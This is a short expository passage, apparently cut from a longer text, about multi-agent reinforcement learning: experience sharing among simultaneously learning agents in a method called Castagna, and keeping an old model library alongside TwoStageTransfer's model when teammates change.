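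Castagna guards against outdated advice by having no permanent teacher. Several agents learn at the same time and share recorded experience instead of telling one another what to do. At each exchange, the source can be the least uncertain agent or the one that has recently done best, and each receiver takes the experience that fills gaps in its knowledge. This method did at least as well as the other transfer methods in four environments, including pursuit and half field offense. But the agents were learning the same task together, so the results do not show whether the method would help one of them work with a new partner.

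In pursuit, where the teammates did change, the most useful safeguard was to keep the old library alongside TwoStageTransfer's model, so that the agent's belief could shift back if the new model predicted poorly. This protects only against poor predictions, so the agent would also need to track its score to notice a mistake like the one at the fork.
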